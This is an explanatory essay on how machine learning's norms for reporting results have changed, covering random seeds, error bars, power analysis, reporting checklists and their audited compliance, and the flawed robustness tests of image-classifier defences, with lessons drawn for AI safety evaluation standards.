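# How machine learning has changed its norms for reporting results, and what that suggests for safety evaluations

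## What a reporting norm is and how to tell that it has changed

Most published claims in machine learning are comparisons, either that one method beats another or that a new model can do something earlier models could not. A reporting norm is a shared expectation about what researchers must state when they publish such a result, whether or not any rule enforces it. Since about 2017, several groups have tried to tighten these norms by asking for repeated runs, tougher tests of security claims, checklists, and standard documents to accompany released models. People who write standards for AI safety evaluations, which test whether a model could cause serious harm, are now attempting something similar, and these earlier attempts are their best available evidence of how such efforts turn out.

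### How a result is made

A team trains a model, which is a large set of adjustable numbers, by running a program that feeds it examples and adjusts the numbers to improve its outputs. The team then tests the model on a benchmark and gets a score, such as 64% of questions right. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models or methods. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) adds the condition that a community has adopted the dataset and metric as its common basis for comparison.

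That score depends on many choices the team made, including how large each nudge should be, how many versions to train, and which one to keep. It also depends on chance. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training or test run, such as the model's starting values or the order of the examples, so a different seed gives a different run of the same method. Readers learn about these choices and seeds only if the team reports them.

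*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) admits that its comparisons of training recipes had assumed, without any check, that running the same recipe twice would give the same score. It likens the missing check to measuring one object twice, to learn how precise the ruler is, before claiming that two objects differ in length.

Here is an invented case. A team has an old training method and a new one. It trains five models with each, changing only the seed, and tests them all on the same 100 questions. The scores, sorted from low to high:

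| Method | Five runs | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 62, 63, 64, 65, 66 | 64 | 66 |
| New | 54, 57, 60, 63, 71 | 61 | 71 |

One author writes that the new method reached 71 against 66 for the old, so the new method is better. Another writes that the old method averages 64 and the new one 61, so the old method is better. Every figure in both reports is true. A third author might add error bars showing the standard deviation between runs, about 1.6 points for the old method and 6.5 for the new. The three-point gap between the averages is no bigger than its standard error, so a careful reader would conclude that five runs are not enough to show which method has the higher average.

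The wide spread is realistic. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine language models 20 times each on mathematics benchmarks, changing only the seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points.

Which of the first two reports is more useful depends on the reader's plans. Someone who will train once should care about the average, while someone who can afford many runs and keep the best may prefer the new method. Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, turned this into a calculation. If $V$ is the score of a single run, the expected best score from $n$ runs is

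$$\sum_v v\,\big(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\big)$$

where $\hat{P}(V \le v)$ is the share of observed runs that scored $v$ or less. On the invented scores, two runs give 64.8 for the old method and 64.2 for the new; three runs give 65.2 and 66.0, and the winner has changed. The same thing happened with real models. On a task of grading the sentiment of sentences, a simple statistical classifier came out ahead of a neural network when the researchers tried fewer than ten settings of each, and fell behind when they tried more.

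Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula is biased and tends to give results that are too low. In the invented case, averaging the better score over every pair of different runs gives exactly 65.0 for both methods.

### Norms, habits and good tests

A norm is different from a habit or a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which ties a norm to people believing both that others will behave in a certain way and that others think they ought to. If a popular software package printed a standard deviation next to every score, most papers would soon include one, but only out of habit. Nobody would feel obliged to include it, and the practice might disappear with the package's next version. If a conference required standard deviations but every author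 could see that colleagues left them out, authors would know they were supposed to report them but would not expect others to comply. So neither a new rule nor a count of the papers that follow a practice is enough to establish that a norm has changed.

Reporting a test well is also different from running a good test. "We trained one model and tested it on 30 questions" is an excellent report of a weak experiment. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, which sets out medicine's standard list of what to report about a randomised trial, contains no recommendations for designing or conducting trials and is "not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument". In practice, though, a reporting requirement can force a better experiment, because nobody can report the spread across seeds without running several seeds.

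The difference matters more for safety claims. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) points out that a safety assessor learns less from a 99.9% benchmark score than from the 0.1% of cases that failed, because a safety claim has to rule out those failures. A developer could report the 99.9% with correct error bars and still have run the wrong test.

Most reporting reforms aim at reproducibility, the ability of other people to reach the same conclusion from the documentation, code and data provided. This is close to the definition in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022). If a second team repeated the invented experiment and got averages of 63 and 60, the conclusion would still hold even though the numbers differed. Usage varies, though. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024)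 use "reproducibility" only when a different team gets the results with the original code and data, and "replicability" when that team writes its own code or collects new data. A reproducibility rate therefore means little unless readers know which definition was used.

### Six ways of pushing a norm

Nobody can amend a norm the way a legislature amends a statute, so reformers have tried to change reporting norms by the following means, often several at once.

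- Demonstrating a fault. In 2018 Peter Henderson and colleagues replicated recent results in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. As Raff and colleagues recount, they found that details such as the seed greatly altered how much improvement there seemed to be.
- A written list. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues wrote one in 2019 for claims that a model withstands deliberate attack. That year Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short structured document published with a model, covering its uses, evaluation and limits. For safety evaluations, McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on the science of AI evaluation, has a best-practice document for outside evaluators.
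- A shared test or software tool, which makes the better practice the easier one.
- A condition of submission: a conference or journal tells authors that it will not process a paper without a completed form. The machine learning conference NeurIPS made a checklist part of its submission process in 2019, in a programme that Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, describe.
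- Public ranking. An outside group scores companies on what they disclose and publishes the order, in the hope that nobody wants to be last.
- Law, which makes disclosure compulsory and can attach penalties.

### Four levels of success

Whether a reform has worked depends on where one looks. Moher and colleagues, in their 2010 *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines*, treat writing a guideline, getting people to follow it and measuring its effect as separate jobs, and remark that few guidelines had been through the last. For machine learning it helps to split the matter into four levels:

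1. The requirement exists. Someone has written it down and announced it.
2. People say they comply. This is self-reported compliance, for example authors ticking "yes" on a form.
3. An audit finds that they do. Someone else reads the paper, card or report and finds the information there.
4. Conclusions become more reliable. People who act on published claims are wrong less often.

The clearest evidence that the first two levels can hold while the third barely changes comes from medicine and biology. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines*, ran a trial with the journal PLOS ONE on 1,689 manuscripts about animal experiments that it received in 2015. Half the manuscripts were handled as usual. For the other half, the journal emailed the authors telling them to complete a checklist based on ARRIVE,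 a standard list for reporting such experiments, and most of them did. Trained assessors then read the accepted papers without knowing which group each belonged to. No paper in either group complied in full. Full compliance is a strict standard, but reporting also improved on only one of 38 subitems, animal husbandry, where compliance rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. Nobody at the journal had checked the completed checklists against the manuscripts.

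Completed checklists do badly when someone compares them with the papers they describe. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported...*, examined 12 published trials whose authors had submitted a CONSORT checklist. Six had used the wrong version. Of the other six, one matched its paper on all the items examined. The sample is tiny, but the researchers offer a plausible explanation, which is that authors misread some items and editors may be reassured just by seeing a completed form. Asking peer reviewers to check may not help either. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* describes two randomised trials covering 421 manuscripts, in which published reports were no more complete when journals asked reviewers to check particular items.

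Machine learning shows signs of the same gap. Pineau and colleagues report that reviewers at NeurIPS 2019 confirmed the presence of code for 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had supplied it, though some reviewers may have missed a link. Magnusson and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, warn that the self-reported rates they collected from language-processing conferences are probably too high. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, found that 6% of the checklists from one 2025 conference contradicted themselves.

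The step from level 3 to level 4 is the hardest to observe, because someone has to redo the work. Most research on checklists examines only the quality of reporting, a limitation that *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) criticizes. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) estimates a reproducibility rate for tens of thousands of conference papers, too many to rerun. It counts how many papers shared code and data, then applies success rates from an earlier project whose researchers had reproduced 6 of 7 papers that shared both and 5 of 15 that shared only data. The paper acknowledges that its estimate is an inference, but it still relies on just 22 papers to turn a level 3 measurement into a level 4 figure.

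Direct attempts to reproduce papers give a less clear picture. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (The Gradient, 2020), Edward Raff describes trying to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. He succeeded with 162, and found that released code was at best a weak sign that a paper would reproduce. This need not conflict with the 6 out of 7, since rebuilding a method from its description is a different test from reproducing a result with shared code. Whether authors answered his questions was much more strongly linked to success. Raff emailed 50 authors, and he reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. Either the papers had left out something essential or authors with sound results are more willing to answer, and his data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

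A result can also be wrong even if it reproduces perfectly. Raff and colleagues give the example of metric learning, where a model learns to judge how similar two things are. Researchers had credited a new technique with gains that came partly from other changes they made to the system. Anyone who reran their code would have got the same inflated number.

Nor does progress at level 3 or 4 prove that the requirement produced it, since authors may have been changing their habits already. The main attempts so far, in order of date:

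| Date | Attempt | Who started it | Means used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Seeds and error bars | Henderson and colleagues | Demonstrating a fault; later a software tool |
| 2019 | Model cards | Mitchell and colleagues | Written list, as a template |
| 2019 | Robustness checklist | Carlini and colleagues | Written list; later a shared test |
| 2019 | Reproducibility checklist | Pineau and colleagues, at NeurIPS | Written list; condition of submission |
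| 2025–26 | Safety evaluation standards | McCaslin and colleagues; NAAIMES | Written list |

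## Showing that results from a few random seeds mislead

In the earliest attempt in that table, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) tested whether readers could trust the usual comparisons between methods in deep reinforcement learning, the branch of reinforcement learning that uses neural networks. At the time, researchers compared methods mainly on simulated robots and old video games. They typically trained each method a few times, averaged the scores and named a winner.

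### One algorithm that looked like two

"Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters" trained an algorithm called TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running, changing only the random seed. It then split the ten runs at random into two groups of five and plotted each group's average over the course of training, as a paper would to compare two methods. The two curves diverged. A t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, gave an average p-value of 0.0016 across training. Although both groups used the same algorithm, most readers would take that result as strong evidence that one method had beaten another.

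Using five runs was normal at the time. Henderson and colleagues list how many runs seven earlier papers used, and none had more than nine. Two of the seven averaged only their best runs, which hides how often a method fails.

The experiment shows that the mistake can happen, but not how often it does. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the plot shows one of them. Henderson and colleagues also did not say how many runs would be enough, and most of their own comparisons use five.

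They also found that results depended on which version of an algorithm's code was used, a problem that extra seeds would not fix. Three public versions of TRPO's code, run with the same settings on HalfCheetah, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points. The standard errors, which measure how far an average is likely to be from its true value, ranged from 140 to 317, so chance does not plausibly explain the differences. Readers therefore learned little from a paper that reported beating "TRPO" unless it also named the code.

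### How many runs a comparison needs

A year later, *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) repeated the demonstration in a form closer to a real paper. It presented two algorithms, "Algo1" and "Algo2", with five runs each on HalfCheetah. Their error bars (95% confidence intervals) barely overlapped, and Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave p = 0.031.

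They also computed a bootstrap interval. The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed scores, with replacement, thousands of times, recalculates the difference in averages each time, and keeps the range that holds the middle 95% of those differences. The range ran from 259 to 1,564 points. It excluded zero, so this test, like the first, found a significant difference between two copies of the same program.

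Colas and colleagues then measured how often such false differences appear. From 42 runs of one algorithm, they repeatedly drew two equal-sized groups at random and tested for a difference between them. A test at the 5% level should find a false difference 5% of the time. With five runs per group, Welch's test found one slightly more often than that, and the bootstrap test about 10% of the time. These runs came from a different algorithm, DDPG, but they suggest that most splits of the TRPO runs would not have shown such a difference.

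With five runs, the more common error is missing a real difference. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG and found a gap of 1,382 points between the averages of five runs, with p = 0.1, which most researchers would call no result. They calculated that if the true gap was that large, a test would have a 51% chance of missing it with five runs per variant and a 19% chance with ten. They ran ten of each and got p = 0.0037.

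The calculation behind this is called power analysis. In a simplified version, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of scores between runs, the same for both methods, and let $\Delta$ be the smallest true gap that the researchers want to detect. The average of $n$ runs has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the gap between two such averages, if independent, has variance $2\sigma^2/n$ and standard error $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

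At the 5% significance level, researchers declare a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. If the true gap is $\Delta$, the observed gaps scatter around $\Delta$ with that same standard error. About 80% of them will clear the threshold if $\Delta$ lies 0.84 standard errors above it. So $\Delta$ must equal $(1.96 + 0.84)$ standard errors, and solving for $n$ gives

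$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{\text{significance}} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $z_{\text{significance}}$ is 1.96 and $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84. Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.05, or five percentage points on a benchmark scored from 0 to 1:

| True gap | Runs needed of each method |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | 99 |
| 1 point | 393 |

Halving the gap quadruples the bill, because $\Delta$ enters as a square.

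The formula also gives the smallest gap that a fixed number of runs can reliably detect. With five runs of each method, a gap must be about 8.9 points or more to have an 80% chance of being detected. A true gain of 3 points would reach significance roughly one time in six, and whenever it did, the measured gain would be at least 6.2 points, the threshold for significance. So if journals print only significant results, readers see few improvements this small, and see those at double their real size or more.

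If the two methods have different variances, the sum of those variances replaces $2\sigma^2$. In the invented comparison of the old and new training methods, detecting a gap of 3 points would take 40 runs of each method, and the team had five.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because researchers have to estimate $\sigma$ from a small pilot study, and small samples tend to underestimate it. In one example from Colas and colleagues, each method needs 17 runs, but a moderately unlucky pilot of five runs would lead researchers to choose 7. They recommend using at least 20 runs in the pilot, running more than the formula prescribes, and setting a stricter significance level than 5%. Their examples also test for a gap in only one direction, which takes fewer runs. For the two DDPG variants, they found 10 runs sufficient, while the two-sided formula above gives 12.

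### What to report when nobody can afford enough runs

Twenty pilot runs was four times as many runs as most papers of the period used in total for a method, and the benchmarks were starting to need more computing. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that training a single method five times on each of 50-odd Atari games took more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor. They accepted that most teams would stay at three to ten runs and asked what those teams could honestly report.

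"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each, which other teams did not have the compute to do. It used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that needs less compute and allows a method two to three hours of play on each game. This gave 2,600 scores per algorithm. The paper then repeatedly drew small sets from the 100 runs to find the range of results that a team with only three, five or ten runs might have published.

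Papers on Atari 100k usually reported the median score across games, and the published medians severely overstated or understated the expected median estimated from the 100 runs. One algorithm, OTR, had looked better than another, DER, in the published figures, but the larger sample suggested that DER might be the better of the two. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that settling such questions with medians on Atari 100k takes closer to 50 to 100 runs than the 20 or 30 that folk wisdom recommended.

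Some comparisons were misleading because papers scored their algorithms differently, not because they used too few seeds. The CURL paper reported the highest score reached during training, while other papers reported the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored another algorithm, DER, the way CURL had been scored, it came out far above CURL. Adding error bars to either score would not have fixed this mismatch.

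They recommended three changes to what papers report. The first was to give an interval for the overall score, computed with a bootstrap that resamples runs separately within each game. The second was to plot a curve showing the share of all runs that exceeded each score, so that readers could see the failures as well as the average. The third was to replace the mean and median with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all scores and averages the rest.

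Suppose that eight runs, pooled from several games, score 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 8 on a scale where 1 is human level. The mean is 1.43, which is above human level even though six of the eight runs scored below 1. The median is 0.5, and it would stay the same if the 0.3 fell to zero. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores (0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9), is 0.55, and the same change would lower it. It also varies less than the median from one set of runs to the next, because it uses half of the scores rather than one or two.

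Agarwal and colleagues published a software library, rliable, that computes all of this, with a worked notebook and the individual scores from their experiments. They also applied the methods to results that other teams had published. On a set of simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their papers claimed to beat. On the Procgen benchmark, they calculated how likely a new method was to beat the old one on a randomly chosen task, where 50% would mean that each was equally likely to win. Several published improvements scored between 50% and 70%.

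An interval around an average still doesn't show how often individual runs fail, which many readers need to know. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two common algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of runs with the PPO algorithm failed. A confidence interval would not show this because it reflects uncertainty about the average, and it shrinks as researchers add runs even though the next run is as likely to fail as before. Even the range within one standard deviation of the mean did not include the failed runs, which formed a separate cluster near zero.

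Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, divided by the range of possible scores on the task. This is more useful to someone who will train one agent and then rely on it, but a researcher who wants to know which of two methods is better on average still needs the confidence interval. A requirement to "include error bars" is therefore incomplete, because an author can satisfy it with whichever bar is shorter.

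### Variation between runs and variation between questions

Someone who evaluates a finished language model often has no training runs to compare. There is one model, and nobody is going to train it again for the sake of an error bar. The main uncertainty then comes from the questions. If a benchmark has $N$ questions and the model gets a share $p$ of them right, the standard error of the score is

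$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

A score of 64% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 73%. With 1,000 questions the standard error falls to 1.5 points.

The two formulas cover different kinds of chance variation. The formula for the number of seeds covers differences between training runs, with the benchmark's questions held fixed. The standard error of a score covers the choice of questions, treated as a random sample from a much larger pool, with the model held fixed. A team could therefore train 100 models and still learn little from a benchmark of 30 questions, or write 10,000 questions and still not know whether its next training run would score the same.

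Most language models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured this variation. With one answer per question, the standard error above already includes it. Asking each question many times and averaging the results removes this part of the error, but not the part that comes from the choice of questions. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same passage provide less information than ten about different passages, so the true standard error is larger than the formula gives.

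*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought this kind of reasoning to language model testing. It treats an evaluation as an experiment and recommends specific ways to run and report it to avoid mistaking noise for a result. Its running example compares two models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", on tests of mathematics, coding and multilingual arithmetic.

Small teams in particular face this danger. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training language models on one or a few graphics processors, describes an evaluation on 36 examples whose ranking changed when Verma expanded it to 500. This is unsurprising, because for a model that gets about half the questions right, the standard error is 8.3 points with 36 questions and 2.2 points with 500.

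### When the answer is a thousand runs

In *Position*, a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that the field cannot fix its comparisons by adding runs, because reliable comparisons take too much computation. They tested eight standard algorithms in 14 classic environments that run quickly, repeating each combination about 334,000 times, which was enough to treat the results as the algorithms' true performance. They then simulated 1,000 smaller studies at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds, and checked how often those studies reached correct conclusions.

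With 100 seeds, the intervals were still at least about 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Unless one algorithm was clearly ahead, identifying the best could take hundreds or thousands of seeds per algorithm in each environment. Jordan and colleagues also found the intervals unreliable in small studies, and advise against trusting bootstrap intervals from general benchmarks with fewer than 100 seeds.

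That advice differs from the earlier papers' because each number of runs was meant for a different purpose. Colas and colleagues set a minimum of 20 runs for a bootstrap test comparing two algorithms on one task. Agarwal and colleagues found that their bootstrap worked with as few as 10 runs, but they wanted one interval for one algorithm and pooled 26 games, so 10 runs supplied 260 scores. Jordan and colleagues wanted the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at the same time, and they used the mean, which extreme scores affect more. A reporting standard of "at least 20 seeds" would be too strict for some of these purposes and far too lax for others.

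Comparing methods that perform similarly can require a thousand seeds. In the worked case with $\sigma = 0.05$, detecting a one-point gap takes 393 runs per method, and detecting a half-point gap takes 1,570. Algorithms near the top of a ranking tend to have similar scores, so ranking them requires the comparisons that need the most runs.

Jordan and colleagues' own solution is to run fewer benchmark comparisons and more experiments on how an algorithm works. In their survey of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, 91% contained benchmark comparisons and 35% contained experiments on how an algorithm works. For example, they tested whether methods that encourage an agent to explore improve its behaviour everywhere or only in the places it visits often. A grid of four rooms was enough to show a difference. If a team can do only one training run, they suggest pausing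 it, switching the exploration method, continuing briefly, measuring the effect, and then resetting the run to try another method.

This is good advice, but such experiments can still need many runs. Jordan and colleagues concede that they are not guaranteed to be easier to analyse, and used 100 runs per condition in the four rooms. Researchers can save compute by choosing questions where each run needs little of it or the expected effect is large. Someone who has to decide which of two expensive systems is safer may not be able to choose such a question.

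### Which fields now report uncertainty

The campaign began in reinforcement learning, but there are only impressions of its uptake there, and no good count. Jordan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that few researchers had adopted the more rigorous and compute-intensive practices. In 2026, Tanaka and Mahmood described the bootstrap interval around the interquartile mean as one of the field's most popular measures of uncertainty. Papers from well outside the original group use it. For instance, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports this interval and computes it with rliable.

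Both descriptions can be true. Researchers can compute the interval by calling a software library on the runs they already have, whereas doing more runs costs money every time. The field seems to have adopted the interval but not the larger number of runs.

Graph learning, which trains models on networks such as molecules or citation links, has the best figures on how many papers report standard deviations. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Ritzert counted a paper as reporting standard deviations if more than 30% of its results included one. By that measure, the share rose from 36.4% of papers in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since.

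These percentages are somewhat uncertain. Ritzert gathered the papers by following citations from a few starting points, so they are not a random sample of the field. In a check on ten papers, 99.2% of the extracted results were right, but the software had missed 36.1% of the results it should have found. Missed results matter less for a yes-or-no count per paper than they would for a total, and extraction errors alone would not easily explain a doubling.

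In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) had pairs of researchers read 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. The papers covered classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease, and segmentation, or outlining an organ or tumour. More than half gave no measure of uncertainty. Over 80% claimed to beat earlier methods, usually with the winning number in bold, but only 13% of classification papers and 10% of segmentation papers backed the claim with a significance test.

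The error bars that did appear were often the wrong kind. Only five segmentation papers, and no classification papers, gave a standard deviation calculated on a separate test set. The others calculated it across overlapping splits of the same data or across different training configurations, or did not make the method clear. An earlier paper from the same group, *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024), found a confidence interval in only one of the 221 segmentation papers. Journals appear to do little better. *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2023) reports that, in a quick survey of three journals, more than 90% of the 2022 papers on three-dimensional segmentation gave no confidence intervals.

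Christodoulou and colleagues found that the typical gain over the next-best method was one percentage point of accuracy and the typical classification test set had 500 images, so a new method often classified about five more images correctly. For each paper with enough detail, they calculated the probability that the second-ranked method was really as good as the winner or better. This probability could be at most 50%. It exceeded 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers, and it exceeded 30% in 58% of classification papers and 25% of segmentation papers.

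The calculation depends on how often the two methods succeed and fail on the same images, which papers almost never report. If the methods mostly agree, a small gap is stronger evidence of a real difference. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the overlap from other datasets and reached the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis with higher and lower values. The analysis accounts only for chance in the choice of test images, so variation between training runs would add to the doubt. Supporting a one-point gain in classification would require a test set at least eight times larger, or about 4,000 images.

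Nobody seems to have published a count like either of these for language model evaluation, so the share of published evaluations with a usable error bar is unknown. Miller's recommendations have been available since 2024, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, software for small evaluations. But we can't infer from their availability how many evaluators use them.

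### Why some fields changed more than others

The compute needed for each run explains part of the pattern, including why reinforcement learning researchers went on using a handful of seeds long after 2017. It cannot explain medical imaging, where a confidence interval over test images requires no retraining, only the per-image scores that researchers already have on disk. The standard error of a benchmark score takes a few seconds to work out with a calculator. If compute were the main obstacle, these would be the first error bars to appear, but they are almost absent in medical segmentation.

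There is a stronger case that ready-made software changed reporting, at least in reinforcement learning, where the measure that rliable computes became popular. But the library was released with an award-winning paper and a worked notebook, so its separate effect is impossible to isolate. Every medical imaging researcher in 2023 also had access to software that computes a standard deviation or a bootstrap interval. A library may instead settle which kind of error bars people use when they already intend to include them. That has a drawback too, since Tanaka and Mahmood complain that the popular interval has displaced any report of how much individual runs vary.

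In graph learning, the leaderboard of the Open Graph Benchmark, a collection of datasets published in 2020, may explain why more papers report standard deviations. A leaderboard can require a standard deviation with each entry, and authors would then already have the number when they wrote the paper. If so, the increase should be steepest after 2020, and papers that use those datasets should report standard deviations more often than papers that do not. Ritzert does not break down the figures that way or offer a cause for the rise. The leaderboard does seem to reduce the use of outdated scores for rival methods. Papers gave such scores less often on the Open Graph Benchmark than on older datasets, which Ritzert attributes to the ease of looking up the current best result.

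Agarwal and colleagues thought that demands from conferences would influence authors more than appeals to good science, and they pointed to the NeurIPS checklist, which includes a question about error bars. Some authors do the work, and *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) cites 16 independent runs in its answer to the checklist question. But tough reviewing is not enough by itself. MICCAI accepts roughly 30% of submissions, and its reviewers still passed hundreds of papers that claimed to outperform rival methods without testing whether they did.

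Agarwal and colleagues also mention the obstacle that more rigour usually means more modest claims. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the contrast between graph learning and medical imaging better than the others do. A graph learning author can print a standard deviation beside every score and put the highest score in bold without changing the claim, but a medical imaging author who computed an interval for a one-point gain on 500 images would often have to withdraw it.

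The graph learning figures give this reading some support. Four papers in five now report standard deviations, but Ritzert found that 67.1% of the papers analysed reported at least one result for a rival method that was significantly worse than one already published for it. In more than a third of such cases, using the better published score would have closed at least half of the gap between the rival and the best known method.

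## Turning known mistakes in robustness tests into a checklist and a shared test

Authors who claim that their model withstands attack look better when they attack it weakly, just as authors in graph learning look better when they report a weak score for a rival method. Running more random seeds does not correct for a weak attack. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers who had re-tested such claims turned the mistakes they found into a checklist, and others built a test that anyone could run.

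### What a claim of robustness promises

An image classifier is a model that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "dog", to a picture. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. A defence is any change to the model or its training intended to prevent such errors.

No defence works against an attacker who can replace the whole picture, so authors have to state a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label. A "black-box" attacker sees at most the model's answers, while a "white-box" attacker knows everything about the model and the defence. Capabilities are usually defined by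 limiting how much the attacker may change the picture. Under one common limit, each colour value of each pixel may move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is written as $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.031.

A complete claim might be that a model keeps 90% accuracy against changes of at most 0.031 by a white-box attacker. If any part is missing, readers can't tell what would refute the claim. A critic who fools the model by changing pictures by more than 0.031 has learned something useful, but has not shown the claim to be false.

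The usual measure is robust accuracy. For a model $f$, test pictures $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and a set $\Delta$ of allowed changes, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, a picture counts only if the model labels it correctly under every allowed change. There are far too many changes to try them all, and the exact calculation is intractable for networks of a useful size. So researchers run an attack, which is a program that searches for a harmful change, and count the pictures for which it finds none.

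The count of safe pictures can only be too high, because a picture counts as safe when the attack misses a harmful change. With too few seeds, a new method might look better or worse than it is, but a weak attack always makes a defence look better.

Random testing is a particularly weak attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tries have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker can search for it instead of trying inputs at random.

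How authors combine several attacks also matters. Suppose that a model labels 100 pictures correctly, that one attack defeats it on 30 of them, and that a second attack defeats it on a different 30. Authors who report the worst result from any single attack will publish 70%. Authors who count a picture as safe only if both attacks failed on it will publish 40%, and only the second figure is consistent with the definition. If $f(a(x))$ is 1 when the model survives attack $a$ on picture $x$ and 0 otherwise, the two figures are the two sides of

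$$\operatorname*{mean}_x\ \min_a f(a(x))\ \le\ \min_a\ \operatorname*{mean}_x f(a(x))$$

### Nine defences accepted at one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. They included all nine papers that claimed robustness to white-box attackers without a mathematical proof, so nobody could say they had picked the weak ones.

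Seven of the nine defences had the same fault. Most strong attacks rely on the model's gradient, which shows how the error would change if each pixel changed slightly. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the harmful changes, so the attack fails even though the model can still be fooled. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients". After correcting for it, and keeping to each paper's own threat model, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

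In one case the original paper already contained evidence that its robustness test was flawed. Its defence, called thermometer encoding, changes how the classifier represents colours. Combined with adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples, it had a robust accuracy of 80% against the paper's white-box attack. But adversarial examples made on a different model, without any knowledge of the defended one, lowered accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker knows more about the defended model and should never do worse, so the white-box attack must have been faulty. A better attack lowered accuracy to 30%, below the 47% of a model with adversarial training alone.

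"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" proposed another defence, which resizes and pads pictures at random. The paper considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

They listed five results that suggest an attack is failing for technical reasons:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
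- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- The attack still fails on some pictures when there is no limit on how much it may change them.
- Random sampling finds harmful changes that the attack missed.
- Raising the limit on changes does not raise the attack's success rate.

A reader can look for these signs without rerunning anything, provided that the paper prints the numbers.

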